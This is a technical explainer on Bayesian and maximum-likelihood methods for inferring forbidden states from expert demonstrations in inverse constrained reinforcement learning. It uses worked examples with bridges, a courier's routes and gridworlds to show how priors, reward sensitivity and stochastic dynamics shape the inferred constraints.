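# Bayesian posteriors over constraints in inverse constrained reinforcement learning

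## Inferring forbidden states from demonstrations

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that uses recordings of an expert at work to infer what the expert was taking care to avoid. Its parent field, reinforcement learning, trains an agent (a program that chooses actions, such as the controller of a car) by rewarding good results. The reward is often easy to write down, such as reaching the destination quickly, but the rules a good driver follows on the way are harder to specify. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging on a highway. A driver can leave a smaller gap in slow, heavy traffic but must leave a larger one at high speed in bad weather. It is difficult to write a formula for the right gap, but drivers demonstrate it every day.

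Evidence for a constraint comes from reward that the expert passed up. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021; usually cited in later work as Malik et al.) illustrates this with a cartoon in which two bridges lead to a goal and the lower one is the quicker route. In the real world a lion occupies the lower bridge, but the simulator that trains the agent contains no lion, so the agent learns to cross there. An observer who sees the expert take the longer route can infer that the lower bridge is off limits without learning about the lion.

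Most methods turn such observations into a single best guess at the rules, while Bayesian methods assign a probability to every candidate set of rules. The difference matters most for places the expert had no reason to visit, such as a third bridge far upstream of the other two.

### Rewards, costs and limits

The standard model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists its five parts as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. In a gridworld, a toy environment common in this literature, the states are squares on a board and the actions are moves to neighbouring squares. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory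 is the sequence of states and actions from one run. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward, J(π).

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s,a) and a limit α. The agent now has to

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ α,

where J_c(π) is the expected total of discounted cost. Everything turns on whether α is zero. Costs are never negative in this formulation, so a limit of zero leaves no room for even an occasional visit to a state-action pair that carries a cost. That is a hard constraint, and it amounts to a list of forbidden states or actions. With α above zero the constraint is soft: some trajectories may run over the limit provided that the average stays under it.

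Driving involves both hard and soft constraints. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) argues that the rule against hitting pedestrians is more natural as a hard constraint than as a penalty in the reward. A delivery firm that tolerates a few minutes of double parking a day, averaged over its vans, has a soft constraint. Soft constraints also suit random environments, where even a careful expert will sometimes incur a constraint cost through bad luck. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav et al., 2022) presents a method for inferring them.

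A large enough penalty would produce the same behaviour as a hard constraint as long as the task stayed the same. Liu and colleagues give a small example of how the two can differ when the task changes. The shortest path to a goal runs through some state and earns 10; the next shortest avoids that state and earns 9. The expert always takes the path worth 9. Forbidding the state explains this, and so does a penalty of 1.5 for entering it, which reduces the reward for the shortest path to 8.5. If the task changes so that the longer path earns only 8, an agent with the penalty will go through the state, but an agent with the constraint will still avoid it.

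Constraints take more computation to learn than rewards, and researchers have asked whether reward inference could be used instead. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Liu and colleagues report that folding the constraint into the reward makes training more stable, but that what the agent learns is then harder to transfer to new environments, and such transfer is most of the reason for learning a constraint.

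### The loop

The usual procedure alternates between finding the agent's best path under the current constraints and updating those constraints. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with a gridworld where the agent wants the shortest path from start to goal. In the first round there are no constraints, so the agent walks straight across. The algorithm then forbids the squares that the agent used and the expert avoided. In the second round the agent finds the best path that respects the new constraint. This path also differs from the expert's, so the algorithm forbids more squares. The rounds continue until the agent reproduces the demonstrations.

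This inference assumes that the nominal reward, meaning the reward the demonstrator was pursuing, is known. Otherwise there would be no way to tell that the expert had passed up reward. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) justifies the assumption on the grounds that many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same behaviour, and fixing the reward removes one source of ambiguity. The assumption remains common, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) lists it as a restriction of existing work, along with the assumption that all demonstrations come from one type of expert.

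Anwar and colleagues turned the loop into something that works with neural networks and continuous states, and theirs is the standard version that returns a single answer. A network takes a state and an action and outputs a feasibility, a number between 0 and 1 for how permissible that pair is; the cost is one minus the feasibility. The feasibility ζ(τ) of a whole trajectory τ is the product over its steps. Each round begins by training a policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected cost under a very small limit. (A limit of exactly zero would rule out every policy, because the network never outputs exactly 1.) The constraint network then moves in the direction

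average over the demonstrations of ∇ log ζ(τ) − average over the policy's trajectories of ∇ log ζ(τ).

The demonstration term raises the feasibility of what the expert did, and the policy term lowers the feasibility of what the current policy does. The terms cancel where the expert and the policy behave alike. The formula comes from maximising the likelihood, which is the probability of the demonstrations if a given constraint were the true one. The underlying model assumes that trajectories with more reward are exponentially more probable. Because retraining the policy is slow, Anwar and colleagues reuse its old trajectories for several updates with corrective weights, and stop once the constraint differs too much from the one under which those trajectories were produced.

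They also add a regulariser, an extra term in the objective that rewards feasibilities close to 1, to select the smallest set of constraints that still explains the expert's behaviour.

Their experiments included two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, which can run backwards more easily than forwards. The hidden constraint forbade every position more than three units behind the origin. The loop learned to match the expert's reward, as did a rival method the researchers adapted from imitation learning. They then applied the constraints learned from Ant to two new agents, a point-shaped robot with a different reward and an Ant with two legs disabled. The new agents performed at expert level only with the loop's constraints. With the rival's constraints, the agents broke no rules but earned less reward than an agent trained without knowledge of the constraint.

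### What one answer leaves out

That transfer test is usually read as a win for the loop, and in 2021 it was. It is also a reason for caution, because the two methods learned different constraints from the same demonstrations, and nothing in the original task, where they did equally well, would have revealed the difference.

Liu and colleagues call constraint inference ill-posed, because different constraints can explain the same demonstrations equally well. For example, an expert who crosses a five-by-five grid from corner to corner by a shortest path visits 9 squares and leaves 16 untouched. Any subset of those 16 could be forbidden without the expert having broken a rule, which makes 65,536 candidate constraints. Demonstrations can make some of these more likely than others, since a forbidden square that blocks a shortcut would explain a detour, but forbidding a corner square that no sensible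 path would use explains nothing about the expert's route.

A preference built into the algorithm determines how such squares are classified. The loop of Anwar and colleagues is biased towards few constraints, so it tends to label them safe. Liu and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Lindner and co-workers that does the opposite, treating any behaviour that is not a mixture of the demonstrated behaviours as unsafe. Either choice is defensible, but an engineer who receives the finished constraint cannot tell whether the demonstrations or the preference decided a given square. The feasibility values do not show this either, although they look like probabilities. An output of 0.7 for a state far from any training trajectory is an extrapolation from one fitted function, and nothing in the training makes 70% of such states turn out to be permitted.

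It is also unclear which set of states the inference should recover. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) considers an expert driving through a forest whose only rule is not to hit trees. A car moving fast enough and close enough to a trunk will hit it whatever the driver does, so safe demonstrations never include that state either. The paper proves that avoiding the trees and avoiding every state from which a crash is inevitable lead to the same set of optimal policies, so the two rules cannot be distinguished from safe demonstrations. In simulations of a car steering around a circular obstacle, with about 200 start and goal pairs, the learned constraint approximated the larger set, which grew when the car had less control over its speed and turning. Because this set depends on the vehicle, a constraint learned from a less agile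 car makes a more agile one needlessly cautious.

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, autumn 2026) addresses the shortage of evidence. Zhang, Chou and Chiu note that inverse constrained reinforcement learning offers few theoretical guarantees of accurate recovery and relies on additional behaviour data for coverage away from the expert's path. Collecting such data can mean letting a robot break the rules. Their method instead learns how the robot moves from the safe demonstrations alone, uses that model to generate nearby trajectories that would have earned more reward than the expert's, and treats these as synthetic violations. This adds evidence close to the demonstrations, where the learned model of motion is most reliable, though the output is still a single neural network.

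### Probabilities over constraints

Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to infer a whole distribution. Usman Anwar is an author of both papers, and the mathematical step between them is shorter than it looks. Write C for a candidate constraint and D for the demonstrations. Bayes' rule is

p(C | D) = p(D | C) p(C) / p(D).

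Here p(C) is the prior, the probability of the constraint set C before seeing any data, and p(D | C) is the likelihood. The posterior p(C | D) is the probability of C after seeing the demonstrations D. Dividing by p(D) makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. The 2021 derivation starts from the same likelihood with a uniform prior, which gives every constraint set equal probability, and keeps only the set with the highest posterior probability. A Bayesian method keeps the posterior probabilities of all the sets. To get the probability that a particular state is forbidden, it adds up the probabilities of the sets that contain that state.

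Suppose a side street would shorten a driver's commute, and before watching anyone drive we give it a 10% chance of being closed to cars, which is its prior inclusion probability. If the street is closed, the driver must take the main road. If it is open, suppose the driver still takes the main road one morning in five. After we see the driver take the main road one morning, the probability of closure is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 36%. A second morning on the main road raises it to 74%, and a third to 93%. The same observations would change the probability much less for a street on the far side of town, which the driver would have little reason to use even if it were open.

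These numbers reflect two kinds of uncertainty, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, link the need to separate them to the safety requirements of practical applications. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, which more data cannot remove. For example, some cars will slide on an icy bend however many drives we have on record. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks as data arrive. If nobody has driven the gravel track behind the farm, we could learn a good deal about it from a few recorded trips. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring an additional feature, such as the road temperature at the bend, can reduce aleatoric uncertainty in practice, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the division itself contains contradictions.

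A street is either closed or not, so uncertainty about a hard constraint like this is entirely epistemic. Data could in principle remove it, but only if they include more than repeated recordings of the same commute. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou and colleagues (2020) pointed out that earlier work had assumed the demonstrations were informative enough to plan new trajectories with confidence. They had the robot account for its uncertainty about the constraints when planning. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) instead presents an algorithm for collecting more informative data. It picks start and goal points from which an expert's path should press against the uncertain part of the constraint boundary, and requests demonstrations there. Both methods need an accurate measure of the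 uncertainty that remains after the existing demonstrations.

A method is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with frequencies. If it gives each of 200 squares in a gridworld a 10% chance of being forbidden, about 20 of them should be forbidden. Small errors matter because a plan passes through many states. Suppose a route crosses 20 unvisited squares, each with a stated 1% chance of being forbidden. If the squares are independent, the chance of hitting at least one forbidden square is 18%. If the real frequency is 5%, that chance is 64%.

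An agent with a new task will take routes that the demonstrations did not cover. The expert walked to one goal, and the agent has to reach another, perhaps by crossing a bridge that the expert never went near. A Bayesian method will assign a probability that the bridge is forbidden, as it does for every other state. Whether the agent should rely on that probability depends on what determined it in the absence of nearby demonstrations, and on how often bridges assigned that probability are actually forbidden.

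## The demonstrator model that later methods inherit

Demonstrations enter Bayes' rule only through the likelihood, which requires a model of how the demonstrator chooses a trajectory. Most methods for inferring constraints, including Bayesian ones, use a model that Scobee and Sastry applied to the problem in 2019 in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A few rely on other evidence, such as rankings of trajectories or the optimality conditions of the expert's planning problem. Scobee and Sastry sought a single best set of constraints, but any posterior that uses the same likelihood also depends on their assumptions about the demonstrator.

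### From reward to likelihood

Take a world in which every action has one certain outcome, and write R(τ) for the total reward of a trajectory τ. If the true constraint set is C, the model gives τ the probability

P(τ | C) = exp(βR(τ)) / Z(C) if τ breaks no constraint in C, and 0 otherwise.

The normaliser Z(C) is the sum of exp(βR) over every trajectory that C permits, which makes the probabilities total one. The parameter β measures how closely the demonstrator pursues the reward. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks among the permitted trajectories with equal probability, and as β grows the probability of the best permitted trajectory approaches one. Scobee and Sastry absorb β into the scale of the reward, so it does not appear in their formulas.

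The exponential comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and the principle selects the most spread-out distribution that agrees with what we know about the demonstrator. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this kind of model treats a demonstrator's poor choices as random mistakes. In the model, the demonstrator may therefore occasionally take a clumsy route but never takes one that breaks a rule.

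Suppose the lower bridge in the two-bridge example earns 2 units more reward than the upper one. The demonstrator takes the upper bridge with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%, if both are open, and with probability 100% if the lower one is forbidden. One crossing by the upper bridge is therefore 8.4 times as likely if the lower bridge is forbidden, and ten independent crossings are about 1.7 billion times as likely.

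For a set D of N independent demonstrations, the probabilities multiply:

P(D | C) = exp(R(τ₁) + … + R(τ_N)) / Z(C)^N if no demonstration breaks C, and 0 otherwise.

The numerator contains only the rewards of the recorded trajectories, so it is the same for every C that the demonstrations respect. The constraints therefore affect the likelihood only through the sum Z(C). Forbidding one more state can only remove terms from that sum, and every term is positive, so the sum shrinks or stays the same. As a result, forbidding anything the demonstrator did not do raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged.

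The size of the increase depends on q, the probability under the current constraints that a trajectory passes through the state. Forbidding the state reduces the sum to (1 − q)Z(C) and multiplies the likelihood of N demonstrations that avoid it by 1/(1 − q)^N. For the lower bridge, q was 88%. A square in a far corner might have a q of 0.1%, in which case forbidding it multiplies the likelihood of 100 demonstrations that avoid it by only 1.1. The factor is exactly 1 only if no permitted trajectory can reach the square in the time available.

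### Why the search has to stop early

If the candidates include every possible set of state-action pairs, the likelihood is always highest for the set that forbids everything the demonstrator did not do. Given a hundred recordings of one commute, for example, the maximum-likelihood set would forbid every other street in town. Scobee and Sastry point this out and consider restricting the candidates to a library of plausible constraints, or penalising large sets. They choose to add constraints one at a time and stop early.

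Their stopping rule uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the mismatch between the distribution of demonstrated trajectories and the distribution that the model predicts. The search ends when the best remaining candidate would reduce this mismatch by no more than a threshold d. They preferred this to a rule based on the probability of the data because that probability changes with the number of demonstrations.

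The divergence is a constant minus the average log-likelihood per demonstration, so a new constraint reduces it by −log(1 − q). The threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used for their main results therefore accepts a state only if q exceeds about 9.5%. This cutoff doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. More demonstrations shorten the list of unvisited candidates, but each remaining candidate must still exceed the same cutoff.

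Scobee and Sastry also remark that under a uniform prior, maximising the likelihood maximises the posterior. This is correct, since Bayes' rule then only rescales the likelihood, but it does little to recommend the approach. If all constraint sets are allowed, the most probable one under a uniform prior closes the whole town, so the stopping rule has to prevent that result in place of a more sensible prior.

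To get the same decisions from Bayes' rule, though, we would have to set the prior odds that a state is forbidden to e^(−Nd), where N is the number of demonstrations and d is the threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, the prior probability that a state is forbidden would be 12% with 20 demonstrations and about 1 in 22,000 with 100. This is a strange prior, because how common forbidden states are should not depend on how many demonstrations we have.

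Keeping only the maximum also discards the strength of the evidence. The final list includes both the lower bridge, with its factor of 1.7 billion, and squares that barely exceeded the threshold. It omits the far corner, so an engineer will assume the corner is allowed, although its factor of 1.1 is hardly evidence either way.

The search also discards constraint sets that explain the demonstrations equally well. Suppose a shortcut runs through an alley three squares long, and nobody who enters turns back. Forbidding any one of the squares, or any combination of them, blocks the same trajectories, so all seven possible sets have the same likelihood. Once the search picks one square, the other two have a q of zero and are never added. In a later task that starts inside the alley, an agent would treat those two squares as safe, whereas a posterior would have kept all seven explanations.

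### The greedy search and its tests

Each candidate constraint is a single state, action or feature, where a feature is a property such as the colour of a square. In each round, the algorithm first computes how the demonstrator would behave under the constraints found so far. A forward pass through time then gives q for every candidate, counting each trajectory only once even if it returns to the same square. The algorithm discards candidates that appear in any demonstration, adds the remaining candidate with the largest q to the constraints, and repeats until the stopping rule applies.

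Checking every combination of constraints would be impractical, because the number of combinations doubles with each extra candidate. After i rounds, the greedy shortcut is guaranteed to remove at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i of the probability that the best i constraints could have removed. That is 75% after two rounds and never less than 63%. The guarantee applies only to the probability removed, so the chosen constraints may not be real.

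Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid with moves in eight directions, a start in the bottom-left corner, a goal in the bottom-right corner and a reward for short paths. From 100 simulated demonstrations, it correctly identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left because demonstrators heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely make that move even if it were allowed, so its q was tiny. With fewer than 10 demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model matched the data closely, but many of the selected constraints were false.

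They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, which they divided into one-foot squares. They sensibly based the nominal reward on recordings of people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. The algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle, but it marked only some of the obstacle's squares and added three empty ones. Marking some of the obstacle's squares made the rest unlikely to be visited, so the rest fell below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to include them would have risked more false constraints.

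The grid results count false constraints but not missed ones. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022), which uses the same grid for comparison, defends this choice. It argues that if no reasonable path goes near a group of blocked squares, the demonstrations cannot reveal the group, so counting it as a miss would be misleading. That is fair to the algorithm, but those squares are the ones that matter for an agent with a new goal, and we cannot use a score that omits them to judge whether the agent is safe.

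Glazier and colleagues learn a penalty for each transition instead of a ban, then convert the penalties into probabilities with a fixed S-shaped curve. Their formula gives a transition with no learned penalty a 27% probability of being constrained, whatever the demonstrations were. These probabilities are rescaled penalties, not a posterior, and the conversion does not calibrate them.

### When actions have random outcomes

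The 2019 formula is exact only when each action has a certain outcome. A driver on ice controls the braking but not whether the car slides, yet a distribution over whole trajectories models the slide as part of the driver's choice. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a trajectory is the sum of the entropy of the agent's actions and the entropy of the state transitions. Maximising this sum therefore favours some actions just because their outcomes are uncertain.

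Suppose an icy road gives a reward of 4 half the time and −4 the other half, while a dry road always gives 2. The usual extension of the trajectory model weights each outcome by its probability times exp(R). The icy road then gets a weight of (e⁴ + e⁻⁴)/2, about 27.3, and the dry road gets e², about 7.4, so the model predicts that 79% of drivers will take the icy road. If ten drivers in a row take the dry road, the data are about five million times more likely under this model if the icy road is closed than if it is open. But the icy road may be open, and the drivers may be avoiding it because they are careful.

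McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, fixed this by switching to causal entropy. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the agent's actions, each one conditional on the state in which the agent chose it. Written out, it is the expected sum of −log π(a|s) over the steps of a trajectory. The policy that balances reward against this entropy comes from working backwards from the last step:

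Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + the average of V(s′) over possible next states s′

V(s) = log of the sum of exp(Q(s,a)) over permitted actions a

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)) if a is permitted, and 0 otherwise.

The model now averages over outcomes before taking the exponential, so the icy road counts at its mean reward of 0. It predicts that 12% of drivers will take the icy road, so seeing ten drivers take the dry road multiplies the odds that the icy road is closed by only 3.6. The two models agree when every outcome is certain, because the outcomes then have no entropy.

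The quantity exp(V) at the start state replaces Z(C). For each candidate constraint, McPherson and colleagues compute the ratio of exp(V) with the candidate to exp(V) without it, and add the candidate with the smallest ratio. One backward pass produces the ratios for all candidates and takes the same order of computation as the 2019 method. Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023) note in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this computation still grows with the cube of the number of states, and they use neural networks to extend causal entropy to continuous spaces. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) also uses causal entropy for stochastic, continuous environments.

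Randomness also changes what it means to obey a constraint, because an agent that can slip cannot guarantee that it will stay out of a square next to its path. McPherson and colleagues give each forbidden state x a threshold ψ(x), and permit an action if its probability of landing in x is at most ψ(x). A threshold of 0 is a strict ban, and a threshold of 1 is no constraint. A recorded slip into a square no longer proves that the square is permitted, because the constraint applies to the risk the demonstrator accepted.

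The thresholds are estimated from the data and have the same bias towards strictness. Lowering ψ(x) never lowers the likelihood unless it rules out a demonstration, so the best value is the lowest one that rules out none, subject to a floor that leaves neighbouring states at least one permitted action. If a demonstrator would tolerate a 25% risk but never had reason to run more than 10%, the estimated threshold is 10%.

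McPherson and colleagues tested the method on a gridworld with 100 simulated demonstrations. Each move had a 10% chance of slipping in one of the seven other directions, or about 1.4% for each. They fixed every threshold at 0.25, so the demonstrator could walk alongside a forbidden square but not step towards it. Because the thresholds were fixed, the experiment did not test whether the method can recover a demonstrator's tolerance for risk. The first three selections raised the likelihood sharply. The gains dropped off after the fourth, though the fifth was still a true constraint. The sixth was a permitted square at the edge of the area that the demonstrations covered, while other true constraints lay outside that area.

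That error follows from the scoring. A slightly sloppy demonstrator would be most likely to enter the unvisited squares at the edge of the demonstrated area, so forbidding those squares raises the likelihood most. Forbidding squares further out barely raises it, whether or not the real constraints include them. Once the real detours have been explained, the ranking reflects expected traffic and provides very little information about where the remaining constraints are.

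Later versions make similar mistakes. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (May 2026) keeps the greedy search and the stopping rule. Given 20 trajectories on a small grid, its algorithm found the forbidden water tiles but also marked ordinary tiles that no expert had visited. Raising the threshold reduced these errors but risked missing real constraints. Varying the tasks can leave fewer tiles uncertain. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021), a follow-up for continuous motion, varied them by drawing 100 random pairs of start and goal points for each constraint it tested.

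### What the model takes for granted

The likelihood measures the reward that the demonstrator passed up, so a mistake in the nominal reward shows up as a constraint. If a driver takes the coast road for the view, a model that rewards only speed will infer a constraint on the motorway. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* raises the related concern that suboptimal demonstrations would lead its method to learn constraints that make the demonstrations look optimal.

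*Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) defends the usual assumption of a known reward for robotics, where the reward is often just the shortest path or time. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) includes a known reward in its definition of the task. The assumption seems reasonable for a robot arm, but less so for human drivers, who want more than speed.

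*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* learns the reward along with the constraints instead of assuming the reward is known. On a 5-by-5 grid with two types of expert, its mean squared error was 0.027, against 0.25 for the method of McPherson and colleagues, which takes the reward as given. If each square is marked forbidden or permitted, those errors correspond to less than one wrong square and about six. Over 50 sets of demonstrations, allowing for two types of expert instead of one lowered the error only from 0.0267 to 0.0233, so most of the gain seems to come from learning a reward at all.

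Even a correct reward leaves its scale undetermined, and that scale includes β. With β at 1, each crossing of the upper bridge favours a closure of the lower one by a factor of 8.4. Halving β reduces the factor to 3.7, and doubling it raises the factor to 56. After three crossings, the evidence ranges from about 50 to 1 up to about 170,000 to 1, depending on β, which nobody measured. The choice of β therefore directly affects the posterior probabilities. Assuming that demonstrations are independent has a similar effect, since a commuter who chose a route once and then kept to it out of habit supplies much less evidence than 100 separate decisions would.

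The model also needs the dynamics, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, to determine which trajectories were available. Scobee and Sastry build the dynamics into the constraint. When a state becomes forbidden, their procedure also forbids every action that leads to it, then forbids any state left with no permitted action, and repeats until nothing changes. The inevitable crashes that Qadri and colleagues studied are the continuous counterpart of these states. Errors in the dynamics therefore make the constraint wrong too.

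*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* added random noise to the motion of simulated robots and found that the methods generally tolerated it until its scale reached about 0.1. Some noise even reduced the constraint violation rate of two methods, because it led them to learn stricter constraints.

The most brittle assumption is that the demonstrator never breaks the rules. If 99 drivers avoid a closed street and one drives through it, every constraint set that contains the street has a likelihood of zero. The benchmark tested this assumption by adding random actions to the expert data so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories broke the true constraint. Violation rates rose and rewards fell as the share grew. The maximum-entropy method held up best, though its performance dropped significantly at 80%. It uses feasibilities between 0 and 1 instead of a strict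 ban, so one violating trajectory lowers a constraint's likelihood without reducing it to zero.

A strict ban is even worse for a Bayesian method, because it can give a constraint set a likelihood of zero. The set's posterior probability is then zero under any prior, and more demonstrations cannot raise it. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown avoid this by giving each violation a finite penalty.

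## How the prior decides beliefs about unvisited states, in a three-route example

Suppose a courier can drive from a depot to a customer by route A, B or D. Under the maximum-entropy model, the courier picks a permitted route with probability proportional to its weight, which is the exponential of its reward. Route A has weight 1, B is a shortcut with weight 2, and D is a detour with weight 0.01. Cell E is a yard across town that lies on none of these routes.

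If everything were open, the courier would take B on 66% of trips, A on 33% and D on 0.3%. We watch three deliveries, and the courier takes A every time, so A is permitted. B, D and E may each be forbidden, independently and with the same prior inclusion probability.

The likelihood of the three trips is 1/Z³, where Z is the sum of the permitted weights:

| Forbidden routes | Z | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
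| none | 3.01 | 0.0367 |
| D only | 3.00 | 0.0370 |
| B only | 1.01 | 0.9706 |
| B and D | 1.00 | 1.0000 |

E does not appear in the table because forbidding it removes no route and leaves Z unchanged.

A prior of 0.5 makes the four rows equally probable in advance. The posterior probability that B is forbidden is the sum of the last two likelihoods divided by the sum of all four, 1.9706/2.0443, or 0.964. The same calculation gives 0.507 for D, while E stays at exactly 0.5.

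With a prior of 0.1, the rows start with probabilities of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. The posterior is now 0.747 for B, 0.102 for D and exactly 0.1 for E.

The evidence was almost equally strong in both cases. Three trips on A multiply the odds that B is forbidden by about 27 and the odds for D by about 1.03, and they do not change the odds for E. Avoiding a cell is evidence that it is forbidden only if the reward would otherwise have led the demonstrator into it. The posterior is therefore almost the same as the prior for D and identical to it for E, so an agent that refuses to enter any cell with more than a 20% chance of being forbidden would cross the yard under one prior and avoid it under the other.

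Once B is almost certainly forbidden, each further trip on A multiplies the odds that D is forbidden by only 1.01, so it takes about 220 trips to raise that probability from 10% to 50%. The probability that E is forbidden stays the same however many trips are made.

### Ignorance that looks like knowledge

*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) is about rewards, but it makes a general argument for posteriors, which is that their uncertainty shows which areas we can't say anything about because no demonstration went there. In the courier example, this works under the prior of 0.5, which leaves E as uncertain as a yes-or-no question can be. It fails under the prior of 0.1, because a 10% chance of being forbidden looks like a fairly confident judgement that the yard is safe, although nobody has gathered any evidence about it. An engineer can't tell the difference from a map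 of posterior probabilities alone and has to compare the posterior with the prior.

With independent priors, the posterior probability that an unvisited state is forbidden can never fall below its prior, because forbidding that state never lowers the likelihood of the demonstrations. It falls only if the courier drives through the state, which takes the probability to zero. Suppose a new delivery crosses 20 unvisited cells, each with a prior of 0.1. The chance that at least one is forbidden starts at 88%, and watching the courier make old deliveries can only raise it or leave it unchanged.

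*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which a robot treats actions as permitted unless the evidence suggests otherwise. The method infers what a person called Alice cares about from the state in which she left a room. It uses the same causal-entropy model of behaviour, but learns reward weights instead of constraints. When an intact vase stood in the middle of the room, the method inferred that Alice had been avoiding it, and the robot walked around it. The researchers then moved the vase far from Alice's shortest path and onto the robot's. No reasonable route of Alice's would have broken the vase there, so the method gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walked through the vase.

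Two simpler methods, which penalised the robot for changing the room or for making some states unreachable, left the distant vase intact. But with these methods the robot failed to harvest apples in a test where Alice's half-filled basket suggested that she wanted more. A cautious default protects the vase but hinders useful changes, much as a high prior inclusion probability would.

The failure also depended on knowing where Alice had started. Shah and colleagues note that if her starting position is unknown and could be anywhere in the room, the method does consider routes that break the vase, so an intact vase becomes evidence again. The equivalent for the courier would be learning that some deliveries began near the yard.

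### How rational is the courier?

The weights also depend on β, the courier's assumed sensitivity to reward. Doubling β squares every weight, so B goes from 2 to 4 and D from 0.01 to 0.0001. Halving β takes square roots. The posteriors after the same three trips are:

| Assumed sensitivity to reward | B, prior 0.5 | D, prior 0.5 | B, prior 0.1 | D, prior 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (routes chosen at random) | 0.874 | 0.874 | 0.340 | 0.340 |
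| half | 0.929 | 0.568 | 0.575 | 0.121 |
| original | 0.964 | 0.507 | 0.747 | 0.102 |
| double | 0.992 | 0.500 | 0.933 | 0.100 |

If we overrate the courier's rationality, we become overconfident that the shortcut, B, is closed. Suppose the original weights and the prior probability of 0.5 that B is closed are correct, and we watch many couriers in many towns. Among those who take A three times in a row, B will be open in 3.6% of cases, but an observer who assumes double the sensitivity will estimate 0.8%. If the prior is 0.1 instead, B will be open in 25% of cases, and the same observer will estimate 7%.

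For the shortcut, this error is cautious, since the agent avoids a road it could have used. For the detour, D, the error is incautious, since the observer underestimates the chance that the road is forbidden. A careless courier would sometimes take D if it were allowed, so a long record without a visit to D is some evidence that D is forbidden. An observer who thinks the courier is too sensible to go there discards that evidence. After 20 trips on A, with a prior of 0.1, an observer who assumes half the original sensitivity gives D a 43% chance of being forbidden, while one who assumes double gives it 10%.

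Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021) avoid modelling the reward at all in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*. They infer task rules such as "always avoid collisions" and "finish this step before that one". Because they don't assume knowledge of the environment's dynamics or the demonstrator's habits, they use a stand-in for the likelihood that depends only on the number of clauses in the rule. Each extra clause that a demonstration satisfies doubles the demonstration's likelihood. This is a version of what *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) calls the size principle, under which the more restrictive of two hypotheses that fit the data has the greater likelihood.

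The maximum-entropy likelihood also favours restrictive hypotheses, but how much depends on the weight of the routes they remove. Counting clauses instead gives "never take B", "never take D" and "never enter E" the same factor of 2³, or 8, because each is true of all three trips. Each then has a posterior probability of 0.889 with a prior of 0.5, or 0.471 with a prior of 0.1. After ten trips the factor is 1,024, even for the yard that the courier had no reason to visit.

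This is reasonable if the candidate rules are few and plausible, and Shah and colleagues assume that the list of candidates is known. Choosing the list then acts much like choosing a prior. If the list includes every cell in town, the inferred rule will soon forbid nearly every cell the courier didn't visit.

### Linking E to something the courier did avoid

So far E has been independent of B. But suppose the yard belongs to the same industrial estate as the shortcut, and we believe that the two have the same status with probability 0.9. At a prior of 0.5, the posterior for E is then 0.9 × 0.964 + 0.1 × 0.036, or about 0.87.

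If we believed instead that B and E had opposite statuses with probability 0.9, perhaps because the town always keeps one of them open for lorries, the same trips would bring E's probability down to 0.13. The likelihood is identical under both beliefs, so we cannot tell from these demonstrations which is right. With enough trips, B's probability approaches 1, and E's approaches 0.9 or 0.1, depending on which prior we chose.

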